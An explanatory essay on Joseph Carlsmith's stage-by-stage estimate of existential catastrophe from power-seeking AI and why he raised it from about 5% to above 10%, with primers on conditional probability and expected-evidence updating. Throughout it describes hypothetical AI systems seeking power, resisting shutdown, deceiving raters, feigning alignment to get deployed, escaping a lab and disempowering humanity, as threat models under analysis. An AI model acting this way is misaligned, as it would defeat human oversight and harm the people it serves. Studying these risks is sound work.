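# How stage-by-stage estimates of catastrophe from power-seeking AI changed after large language models

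## Background on multiplied probabilities and how belief should change

Some estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence are made by splitting the path to catastrophe into stages, giving each stage a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. This kind of argument is called conjunctive because its conclusion follows only if every stage holds. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The paper multiplies the probabilities of six premises and arrives at a chance of about 5% that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Thirteen months later, Carlsmith put the figure above 10%.

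Whether a change like that reflects good or bad reasoning depends on two parts of probability theory, which cover how the probabilities of stages combine and how a belief should change with new evidence.

### Why the stages multiply

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Mathematicians write it P(B | A) and read it as "the probability of B given A".

Take a house with a boiler in the cellar and an electric pump that keeps the cellar dry. The owner wants to know how likely the boiler is to drown this winter. She thinks a severe storm has a 50% chance of arriving. If it does, there is a 40% chance that the power fails and the pump stops. And if there is a storm and the pump stops, there is a 50% chance that the water reaches the boiler before the power comes back. Now imagine a hundred winters like this one. Fifty of them bring a storm, twenty of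 those fifty also bring a power cut, and in ten of those twenty the boiler drowns. That is 10%, or 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5. Multiplying is just a way of taking a fraction of a fraction. In general:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The probabilities of the stages can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent, provided that each figure assumes the earlier stages have happened. If the chance of a power cut is 4% in a winter without a storm, the average over stormy and quiet winters is 22%. An owner who mistakenly used 22% for the second stage, instead of the 40% that applies after a storm, would get 5.5% for damage to the boiler instead of 10%. Critics of conjunctive arguments suspect that this mistake is common and call it the multiple-stage fallacy. The product can also be too low because it covers only one route to the damage. The 10% leaves out, for example, a burst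 pipe that could flood the boiler in a winter with no storm. Carlsmith acknowledges that his own premises have the same limitation and treats their product as a lower bound.

Multiplication also limits how much news about any one stage can raise the overall estimate. When the storm arrives, the owner's estimate doubles from 10% to 20%, because the storm's probability rises from 50% to 100%. If she had initially given the storm a 95% chance, its arrival would have raised her estimate by only about a twentieth. So a large increase in a conjunctive estimate has to come from stages the forecaster had thought doubtful, or from several stages at once.

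### Power-seeking AI and the order of events

Here, power-seeking AI means an AI system that tries to gain or keep influence over people or resources in ways its designers did not intend. Carlsmith separates this from ordinary malfunction with the example of a system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but the engineers can still switch the system off and fix it. A system that resists being switched off, or breaks into other computers to get more processing power for its task, is more worrying. Power helps with nearly any goal, so a system that makes plans and understands how money or computing capacity would advance them has a reason to acquire those resources, whatever its final goal. This is usually called instrumental convergence. As an early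 sign of it, Carlsmith pointed to a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, rewarded one team for staying out of sight and the other for spotting them. The players learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them, although nobody rewarded them for touching these objects. He granted that the setting was very simple and that it was unclear how much the players planned, so the game illustrates the argument better than it proves it.

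The fear is that such systems could gain so much power that humans permanently lose control of their future. That would probably be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event, such as extinction, that drastically and permanently reduces the value of humanity's future.

The early estimates and the early landmarks in large language models (AI systems trained to predict text, and then often trained further to follow instructions) fall in this order:

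- **2020:** OpenAI presents GPT-3.
- **April 2021:** Carlsmith makes his report public, with an estimate of about 5%.
- **May 2022:** Carlsmith adds a note to the report: his estimate is now above 10%.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and language models reach a mass public.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.

The first published rise, in 2022, therefore came six months before ChatGPT, so neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 can have caused it. Carlsmith also already knew about GPT-3. His 2021 report discusses it and leaves open whether a system of that type does anything close to planning. When he announced the draft in the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he invited feedback and described his views as rough and unstable. He had time between the first figure and the second to consider new evidence and other people's arguments, and to rethink his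 own.

### The expected-evidence rule

How should a probability change as evidence arrives? Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, gave one constraint a name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). If a person knows that some observation is coming, the probability they hold today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold afterwards, with each possible outcome weighted by how likely it is. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

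P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

This calculation also multiplies the probabilities of successive stages. H can come true with E or without it, and each route has two stages. Multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding the two products gives the total probability of H.

Carlsmith explained the rule in 2023 with an example about GPT-6, which nobody had built yet. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom (his shorthand for existential catastrophe from AI that escapes human control) at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today has to be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. They should already be worried before GPT-6 arrives, because they already think it will probably be scary smart.

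He added a version in which things go wrong. This time the person tells themselves, from a comfortable distance, that a scary-smart GPT-6 would take them only to 20%. Their estimate today is then 18%. The model arrives, it is as clever as they had expected, and they find themselves at 50% after all. Such a person could lose money in a predictable way. Before the release they would happily agree to sell for $30, should GPT-6 turn out scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, since they expect to value that ticket at $20. When the time comes they value it at $50 and have to hand it over for $30. (Collecting on a bet about doom presents difficulties of its own, which the example ignores.)

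A rational person can sometimes predict which way their opinion will probably move. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of going up to 50% and a 20% chance of going down to 10%. The rise is 8 points and the fall is 32 points, and 0.8 × 8 equals 0.2 × 32, so the expected change is zero even though a rise is more likely. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Abram Demski (2019) gives the extreme case of someone who believes in a universal law. They should expect to grow slightly more confident each time no counterexample appears, and should also accept that a single counterexample would destroy the belief.

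Conjunctive estimates are especially prone to this kind of drift. Carlsmith illustrates it with a boat on a river, an example he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace. The people aboard think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. One mile on, they will see a sign if the river is clear. Most likely there will be no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%, even though they still expect to survive. An AI estimate can behave the same way when its early stages are likely and its late ones are not. The total rises as capable systems get built, and the forecaster may have expected it to. But this rise has a limit, which is 10% in the boat example. If the people pass the place where the sign would have stood and their estimate is 50%, the missing sign cannot be the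 reason. Either they have learned something about the size of the waterfall, or the 8% was wrong to begin with.

The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose p is today's probability and q is the chance that it will later reach at least x times p. Because probabilities are never negative, the average of the later estimates must be at least q × x × p. Under the rule, that average equals p, so q can be no greater than 1/x. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. The same limit covers rises at any point in the future. If a forecaster stops looking at evidence the moment the estimate reaches x times p, the average final estimate is still p, so the same calculation applies. The limit can be reached exactly, as it was for the owner of the boiler, who had a 50% chance of a storm doubling her estimate.

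This bound tightly limits how much someone with a very low estimate can expect it to rise. Carlsmith's example was the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the chance of AI doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that evidence will ever raise it to 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%. A rise from 5% to 10% is unremarkable by this standard, because Carlsmith only needed to think in 2021 that his estimate had at most a 50% chance of doubling.

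*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a way to test a whole series of estimates without knowing the evidence behind them. It measures movement by adding up the squares of each change in a probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational person, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who starts at 5% has an uncertainty of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, so if they eventually learn the truth, their movement should average 0.0475. A step of one percentage point adds 0.0001 to movement, so a person who moved only in such steps would take 475 of them, on average, to reach 0% or 100%.

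At one step a week, that is about nine years, so frequent small changes can be reasonable. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* similarly argues that a rational person who keeps learning about AI might shift by a percentage point in most weeks. The post adds that in practice people make larger, less frequent changes, partly because they only occasionally work out a new estimate. A jump between published estimates may therefore be the sum of many small changes that nobody wrote down.

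Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, made by more than three thousand people between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. So even people who forecast with some care tend to change their minds too much, and a revision doesn't prove that the forecaster has learned something. The test needs a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only where total movement is at least 3. A rise from 5% to 10% counts for 0.0025, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 such rises. Published estimates of AI catastrophe usually come in sets of two or three, so the useful evidence is the reasons forecasters give for changing them.

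### Three kinds of revision

Those reasons fall into three kinds, which the GPT-6 example can illustrate. A person at 42% who sees a scary-smart GPT-6 and goes to 50% has made an evidence-driven revision, because an observation that was not certain beforehand has changed the estimate. Had they been 100% sure of a scary-smart GPT-6, its arrival should not have moved them at all. A person at 18% might think harder, a year before the release, about how they will feel when they meet the model, realise that their estimate would then be 50%, and raise today's figure to 42%. This is a consistency correction, because they have changed a number that did not fit their other beliefs, without any new event prompting it. Finally, the person at 42% might decide that a trusted colleague who says 10% deserves equal weight, and settle on 26%. This is a change of method, meaning a change in how someone combines,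 discounts or weighs the figures.

The expected-evidence rule applies directly only to revisions prompted by new evidence, because it describes someone who has already worked out everything their beliefs imply. A forecaster who makes a consistency correction is admitting that they hadn't done this. Correcting a bad number is still better than keeping it to look consistent, but the correction is evidence about the forecaster's earlier reasoning and says very little about AI. In practice, the two kinds of revision overlap. A striking new model can prompt someone to notice what their old beliefs already implied, and to them this may feel just like learning something new.

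A worse error than sloppy arithmetic is to let no observation count against a conclusion. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described the logic of their trials. A wicked life showed that the accused was guilty, but so did a virtuous one, because witches supposedly put on a show of virtue. Both fear and calm in prison counted against her. This reasoning violates the expected-evidence rule, because if a virtuous life makes guilt more likely, a wicked one must make it less likely. An AI forecaster would make a similar error by growing more worried when a model deceives its users but no less worried when models behave well, on the grounds that a really dangerous system would hide its intentions.

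Sometimes, though, an estimate should stay the same. Demski points out that failing to make an observation counts in the opposite direction from making it, but can be very weak evidence. If catching a model in a deception would raise someone's estimate, then a serious search that finds none has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly. Some observations carry no information either way. If the people in the boat cannot hear a waterfall of any size from two miles off, silence should not change how worried they are. They go wrong only if they would have treated a distant roar as bad news and yet take no comfort from the quiet. To judge whether a published estimate of AI catastrophe responds to evidence in this way, a reader needs to know what the forecaster saw that changed the number, and what they could have seen that would have moved it the other way.

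## Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5 percent

Carlsmith argued from six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. By 2070, it becomes possible to build AI systems of a certain dangerous kind (65%), and people have strong incentives to build them (80%). Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that look good enough to use (40%). Some of the unsafe ones are deployed, seek power and do enormous damage (65%). The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control (40%), and that loss ruins the future (95%).

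A probability below 100% means the premise could be false, and for most premises Carlsmith explained how he thought that might happen. Later evidence can strengthen or remove these doubts, so exactly what he doubted matters more than the percentages.

### Which systems, and what counts as aligned

Carlsmith calls the dangerous kind of system APS, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some, but not necessarily all, of the tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. He set this bar low on purpose, and accepted that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

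Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Someone who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it is doing this. Carlsmith thinks AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was doing it too, but that a thermostat isn't. Writing an excellent business plan on request isn't enough to qualify a language model, because the model need not have chosen the words to advance any objective of its own.

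A system has strategic awareness if it plans using a model of the world that is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Roughly, it should be able to work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

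The argument also needs a definition of safe. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than its competence. An employee who cleverly steals the company's money is misaligned, but one who gives a bad presentation is not. A system is "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it doesn't engage in misaligned power-seeking on any of the inputs it actually receives. A fully PS-aligned system wouldn't do so on any physically possible input. A system that would empty a bank account if given the password can therefore be practically PS-aligned if it never receives the password.

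Developers can therefore reach practical alignment either by giving the system objectives that are safe across a wide range of situations or by keeping it within a narrow range where it behaves safely. The second option makes the third premise less likely than it first sounds, because people can use an imperfect system safely.

### Whether anyone builds them

Carlsmith's first premise is that building APS systems will become possible and financially feasible by 2070, and he gave it a probability of 65%. He spent little time on it, relying on his own sense of where AI was heading, expert opinion and recent work at Open Philanthropy. That work included a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. He also cited a 2017 survey of AI experts, but warned against giving its numbers much weight. Depending on the wording of the question, the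 experts' median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%. When they were asked about the full automation of labour by the same year, the median was 3% or 10%.

Carlsmith could imagine putting the chance that the technology arrives by the deadline somewhat below 65%, but thought a figure under 10% would be "weirdly confident". The remaining 35% is the chance that it takes longer, and he named no particular obstacle that would delay it. Some of that 35% therefore covers cases in which the danger comes later, and he noted that a later deadline would raise his numbers.

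Carlsmith's second premise, to which he gave 80 percent, is that there are strong incentives to build APS systems. He put most weight on their usefulness. People want AI to help run companies, design policy and act as personal assistants, and these tasks benefit from planning and a rich understanding of the world. But he also uses "incentives" in an unusually wide sense. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, the easiest way to train a capable system might also produce planning and a rich understanding of the world, for example by exposing the system to huge amounts of text. These properties might even emerge in a large neural network that nobody meant to turn into an agent.

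Carlsmith's 20% doubt comes mainly from the possibility that agentic planning combined with strategic awareness isn't that useful or necessary, even for tasks that seem to demand it. Collections of specialised systems might do those tasks instead, or neural networks that don't plan in the relevant sense. He thought people had a poor record of inferring that AI would need some ability because humans use it for the same task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need.

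A collection of simple systems can itself be an APS system, which narrows the doubt. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, and a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. Together the three programs plan strategically, though none has the goal of running the company. Premise 2 fails only if the collections people want are not themselves APS systems.

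### Whether misaligned systems go into use

**Premise 3: practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to develop than misaligned ones that are still superficially attractive to deploy (40%).** One reason to expect this difficulty is that developers have to train on a proxy for what they want. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns from human ratings. A top rating is a decent sign that a person likes what the system did, but a much more capable system that aims at the rating itself could get it by deceiving the rater or, in an extreme case, by physically forcing the rater to press the button.

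Even with a perfect measure of success, training can still produce a system that scores well while pursuing something else. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans care about sex, food and status, and many use condoms to avoid having children. Developers also do not understand in detail how their systems work, which makes it hard to check what objectives those systems have learned.

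On the other hand, Carlsmith thought it plausible that selecting very strongly against observable power-seeking during training "goes a long way", as long as people kept realistic control over the system's capabilities and circumstances after release. Researchers might also have close to fifty years to work on the problem.

He was also unsure about the comparison in the premise. A misaligned system has to look attractive to deploy, and the most discussed way is by pretending to be aligned. He considered this possible but "a fairly specific behavior". The system would have to care enough about the future to want deployment, gain enough from being deployed, and escape detection by people who would probably be looking for such deception. If no system deceived them, he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems in advance, and liability, regulation and fear of personal harm to make developers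 cautious. But some developers might knowingly release a doubtful system because it was extremely useful or a competitor was about to release one.

The word "observable" is important here. If models stop showing any sign of power-seeking in tests, that supports the hope that training works. But a model capable enough at deception would produce the same results, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aeroplane.

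**Premise 4 is that some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).** That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, in 2021 dollars. The probability is higher than for premise 3 because it assumes premise 3 is true, meaning that unsafe systems people are tempted to use are much easier to build than safe ones. Many companies and governments would then be tempted to use them, and the careless ones would put pressure on the rest. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination and compared the problem with climate change.

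Carlsmith gave three main reasons for the 35% doubt. He expected a good number of warning shots before any failure on this scale, so the premise requires that people fail to respond to them adequately. The systems might also have short time horizons or limited abilities, which would reduce the damage. Finally, markets, regulators and developers have strong reasons to prevent trillion-dollar failures. He gave the example of a cleaning robot that kills its owner's cat. If every robot did this, the maker would notice or recall the product before many more cats were killed.

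In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith suggested that a warning shot might be an AI system that breaks out of a laboratory and steals cryptocurrency, or one that kills people. He was confident that people would notice such an event but much less confident that they would prevent another. People he knew who worked on preventing pandemics had been disappointed by how little governments did after COVID-19. Developers might also apply a superficial fix, such as penalising a system for lying, which may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect.

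A warning shot would support premise 3 by showing that alignment is hard, but it would also count against premises 4 and 5 by giving people a chance to act. Whether the total estimate should rise or fall depends on what people do next.

### From damage to catastrophe

Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to premise 5, that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He stressed that a trillion dollars of damage is still far from the end of human control. Serious accidents could lead to recalls, new laws, treaties or bans. He pointed out that nuclear accidents had contributed to big cuts in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that humans have so far refrained from cloning themselves, mainly for ethical reasons. The other 60% is essentially the chance that the world "gets its act together", which he considered more likely if AI improved gradually.

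But a world that had reached this stage would be in a dire position, because it would have failed to make its systems safe, deployed them anyway and failed to stop a huge disaster. It would have less time to correct course if progress were rapid, and might still fail if progress were gradual. The premise also doesn't require a single AI system to take over the world. Carlsmith observes that no single human conquered the chimpanzees, yet humans as a group dominate them.

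**Premise 6: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).** He admitted that he hadn't thought about this much. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the systems in charge would create a good future. They might converge on good values as they became more intelligent, or they might be conscious and have lives worth living. He thought it a bad idea to count on intelligent systems adopting a goal because it is right. He added that humanity might one day choose to share power with AI, but the premise concerns an unintended loss of control.

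### The product and its limits

Multiplying the six figures gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The last column of the table shows the total if one premise were certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Total if certain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
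| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. Humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

If companies built APS systems tomorrow for obvious commercial reasons, premises 1 and 2 would both be confirmed and the product would rise to 9.9%. Progress in building capable agents can therefore nearly double the estimate, but can't by itself raise it above 10%. A higher estimate would require different views about alignment, deployment or correction, or about dangers outside the six premises.

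Carlsmith called the product of these probabilities a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without passing through every stage. A misaligned system might escape before anyone chose to release it, someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for cases like these, and called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". He left out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

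### How loosely Carlsmith held the numbers

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the figures "very lightly". He published them because readers would have learned even less about what he thought, and where they disagreed with him, from a phrase like "significant risk". As a check, he also worked through a version with three premises and again got about 5%.

When Carlsmith used low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. In 2021, replying to comments on the draft, he put the bottom of the range at 0.1%. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In the March 2022 talk, after his estimate had risen, he said that he could reach 40% or more in some moods and go "quite low" in others.

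He also had doubts that weren't about any single premise. He thought the whole story was "a very specific way things could go", and suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed AI risk with, many of them friends and colleagues, already worried about it. He tried to adjust his probabilities for both problems, but only hazily, so nobody can tell how much of the 40% for premise 3, for example, reflects the difficulty of alignment and how much is a general discount for these doubts.

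The wording is loose too. Carlsmith didn't think the premises were precise enough for a prediction market, where a judge must be able to settle each bet. He didn't say what level of spending makes incentives "strong", or when one system counts as "much harder" to develop than another. Two people could agree about every fact and still assign different probabilities to premise 2. The same person could also interpret it more generously a few years later and report a higher probability without having learned anything.

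All this makes a later change in the total hard to interpret. A rise from 5% to 10% is within the range over which Carlsmith's estimate varied with his mood. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, an estimate that goes from 1% to 10% and back three times has already moved more than a rational person starting at 5% should expect to move before learning the truth, though mood swings don't bring anyone closer to it. The total also doubles if the probabilities of premises 2 to 5 rise modestly, from 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 95%, 48%, 77% and 48%.

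In 2021, a reader of the draft asked Carlsmith what evidence would raise his estimate. He replied that it would go up if the considerations he had listed against the argument turned out not to apply or came to seem less plausible, for instance if specialised systems proved inadequate for the work people wanted done, or if training failed to remove power-seeking. He would also give a higher figure if a body of experts as established as climate scientists, with models as good as theirs, agreed on a much higher risk, or if people with a proven record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead put the risk of this one above 5%.

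## How Carlsmith's figure rose above 10 percent

In a lecture at Harvard in March 2022, Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen from about 5% to "something above 10%". He had made this change within eleven months of publishing the original figure and eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he added a note about it to his report in May 2022. His estimate rose even though AI risk still had no body of experts as established as climate scientists, and nobody had built an APS system on which to test whether training removes power-seeking.

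Carlsmith also told the audience that basically everything in the lecture was already in the report. His probability estimate had roughly doubled even though his argument had stayed much the same.

### A new total without new premises

In the lecture, Carlsmith went through the six probabilities from April 2021 and said he had since become more worried, "especially for premises two through five". He gave no new values because he hadn't settled on any. In the copy of the May note on the original public draft, he wrote only that his estimate had risen to above 10%.

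Carlsmith had worked out his old numbers more carefully than the new total, for which he described no similar method. When a listener at Harvard asked about the old numbers, he said he had surveyed himself over a period of weeks, then looked at the medians and at how much his answers varied. He also imagined choosing between winning $10,000 if a premise turned out to be true and winning $10,000 if he drew a red ball from an urn in which 70% of the balls were red. Anyone who prefers the urn thinks the premise is less than 70% likely, and changing the share of red balls until both bets look equally good gives a probability.

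It isn't quite clear what the new total covers. When asked at the lecture how likely he thought it was that all six premises were true, Carlsmith answered that this was the figure above 10%. But in the version of the note beside the premises in the report, he called it his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In 2021, he would have put that overall probability a percentage point or two above the product of the premises' probabilities, which was about 5%. So the figure rose either from about 5% or from 6 or 7%, and in the second case it may not have doubled. Carlsmith later described the change as more than a doubling.

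In March 2023, Carlsmith announced a version of the report less than half as long, written for an Oxford University Press essay collection. Its conclusion, which he quoted in the announcement, gives a total of "greater than 10%" but describes the stages only in words. He thought it more likely than not that powerful AI agents would become feasible within his lifetime, and he expected strong incentives to create them. He found it "quite plausible" that making them safe would be difficult, and plausible that people would deploy them anyway and then fail to contain the damage. Readers can't recover percentages for the stages from this wording, because "plausible" could describe a 40% chance or a 60% chance.

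The collection, *Essays on Longtermism*, came out in September 2025. A blogger had already summarised Carlsmith's contribution in October 2023, in *Summary existential risk from power seeking AI*, after asking him for feedback. The summary covers the argument stage by stage but gives only two of Carlsmith's probabilities. He thought it more likely than not that the systems would be feasible by 2070, and he put the overall probability above 10%. The summary would probably have included revised probabilities for the other premises if Carlsmith had given them. The lecture, the note and the announcement don't include them either, so there is no breakdown of the new total to compare with the one from 2021.

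### Why he thought 5 percent was too low

Carlsmith explained the change in May 2023, in the essay that contains the GPT-6 example. He wrote that he had realised "fairly quickly" after releasing the report that 5% was too low, because of what it implied about a world in which APS systems had arrived. With premise 1 certain, his other figures gave about an 8% chance of catastrophe. When he imagined looking at a machine that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, or at billions of such machines, he did not think he would feel 92% safe and expected to be very scared.

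The 92% chance of safety slightly overstates how complacent Carlsmith's earlier view was. It covers every future in which people could build APS systems, including those in which they have no strong incentive to. Carlsmith was imagining systems that exist, so the better figure assumes that premises 1 and 2 are both true. The 2021 estimates then give a 9.9% chance of catastrophe, and he should have expected to feel about 90% safe. The 92% also leaves out catastrophes after 2070, such as one in 2075 from systems that became feasible in 2068. Both corrections are small, though, compared with the gap between a 92% chance of safety and his expectation that he would be very scared.

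Carlsmith's old figure could still have been consistent, because the 8% is an average over all the futures in which the systems arrive. If half of those futures would leave him at 15% and the other half at 1%, the average is still 8%. The figure was inconsistent only if he expected to be frightened in most of those futures, or extremely frightened in some, as he evidently did. He wrote that 5% seemed to imply that the arguments for doom would probably come to look confused as the evidence arrived, and he wished he had thought harder about whether he expected that.

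Correcting the mistake is easy once he has a figure for his future fear, because he can multiply it by 65% to get today's total. To reach 10%, he needs to expect to be only a little over 15% worried when the systems arrive:

0.65 × 0.154 ≈ 0.10

If "very scared" meant a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, his total should have been almost 22%. He has not published the probability he meant by "very scared" or a total more exact than "above 10%", so readers cannot tell whether the new total removed the inconsistency or only reduced it.

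Carlsmith himself raised an objection to treating a forecast of his own fear as evidence. People with a phobia of flying know they will feel sure of a crash once they are on the plane, but they would be wrong to raise their estimate in advance. He called the matter a judgement call, and sided with his future self mainly because that person will have far more data. He also thought that some things are hard to take in from a distance. A young man who signs up for a war may know that friends of his will die and still have little idea what that means. Carlsmith accepted that the principle also applies in reverse. If he one day meets a very advanced system and finds it less frightening than he had expected, his earlier self was missing something.

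This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't show which number was wrong. Carlsmith had rough reasons for the 8%, such as the chance that developers would catch unsafe systems in testing or that governments would act after a disaster, whereas his fear came from imagining a scene. A forecaster could equally conclude from the mismatch that the scene was too vivid. Carlsmith had another reason to distrust his first answer, because Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the report, had pointed out mistakes of this sort to him years before.

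### Language models and his gut feeling

Carlsmith's estimate had already doubled by March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The essay came out two months after GPT-4, and much of it is about how ChatGPT and its successors felt to him, but that discussion concerns a later change in his gut feeling.

Carlsmith first heard about AI risk at a picnic in 2013, where he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He came to take the argument seriously, but for years it didn't feel real. When he thought about nuclear war he could see burning cities, but AI made him think of nanobots, which he struggled to imagine. Late one night at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he then worked, he asked someone passing through the kitchen how to picture an AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives."

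At the time, Carlsmith treated his lack of fear as evidence that perhaps he should be more sceptical of arguments he accepted intellectually but didn't feel in his gut. By 2023 he gave his gut scepticism less weight, partly because he had noticed himself feeling surprised by things he already expected. He knew about the scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more training data and computing power, and he had no particular theory about why the improvement would stop. He wrote that, given his explicit beliefs, the latest models were not and should not have been very surprising. Yet when he first used one, he felt that this was the "real deal".

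Smaller surprises followed the same pattern. Carlsmith had used Siri for years, but he had not imagined that people would simply talk to clever machines, and he felt something shift when one answered him in a human-sounding voice. When a friend told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, he readily agreed. Months later, in April 2023, he read that researchers had put 25 AI agents in a simulated village, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party, and he took more seriously the idea that our own world is a simulation.

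Someone who already expected all this had little to learn from seeing it, at least about AI. Carlsmith considered whether his growing worry might be a legitimate response to new evidence and answered "maybe", but he suspected that he had just been "messing up". He allowed that some of the events of those months were informative, and that not all of them were bad. Encouragingly, the public was more sympathetic to worries about AI than some of the most pessimistic people had expected.

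Carlsmith's reported total was above 10% in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and was still above 10% in March 2023, when ChatGPT was widely used. Because the figure is open-ended, his estimate could have risen from 11% to 30% without changing it, but he did not report a rise. The only revision he described in the essay, which came out after GPT-4, was the earlier one to above 10%.

### What had to change in the premises

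Raising premises 1 and 2 to reflect AI progress would not have been enough to produce the revision. Even certainty about both would have left Carlsmith's figure just short of 10%, and a year after the lecture he still said only that the systems in premise 1 were more likely than not to arrive in his lifetime. Raising premise 1 to 80% and premise 2 to 95% would have given 7.5%, and even those increases would have been a lot to conclude from the models of 2021 and early 2022.

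The limit is less strict if the new total includes catastrophes that don't fit the six premises. Carlsmith allowed one or two percentage points for those in 2021. Adding them would bring the result to 11 or 12% if premises 1 and 2 were certain, but to no more than 9.5% if premise 1 were 80% likely and premise 2 were 95% likely.

AI progress can also affect the later premises indirectly. Carlsmith put premise 3 at 40% partly because researchers might have nearly fifty years to work on alignment. If systems arrive in 2035 rather than 2065, researchers have much less time, and there are more years before the deadline in which things can go wrong. A forecaster who reasons this way has still changed the estimates for premises 3 to 5, and so cannot attribute the higher total simply to AI getting better.

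To double the total by changing only one of those premises, Carlsmith would have had to raise premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 78%. Raising premise 4 alone would not have been enough, even at 100%. Increases of 8 to 15 points in each of premises 2 to 5 would also double the total, and they fit what he said in the lecture about which premises had moved. He might have found it hard to name the reason for such small changes, since a conversation or a bad mood could shift an estimate of the difficulty of alignment by about eight points.

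Carlsmith's remark about premises 2 to 5 also fits his later explanation. Deciding that catastrophe is more likely once APS systems are feasible doesn't change the probability that they will become feasible, so premise 1 stays the same. Premise 6 was already at 95% and had almost no room to rise. The increase therefore has to come from the four premises in between, whether or not he had learned anything new about any of them. He may have changed the total first and only afterwards inferred that those premises must have risen, which would explain why he had a new total but no new premise figures. But the remark would also be true if he had reconsidered the four premises one at a time and not written down the results, so it doesn't show which he did.

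### What kind of revision it was

Carlsmith described the increase as a correction for consistency and cited no event that prompted it. He did ask whether new evidence could have justified it. Under the expected-evidence rule, he should have thought in 2021 that his estimate had less than a 50% chance of doubling, and he wondered whether anything worrying enough had happened since. He wrote "Maybe", but added that perhaps he "was just wrong", in which case it was best to admit the mistake and move on.

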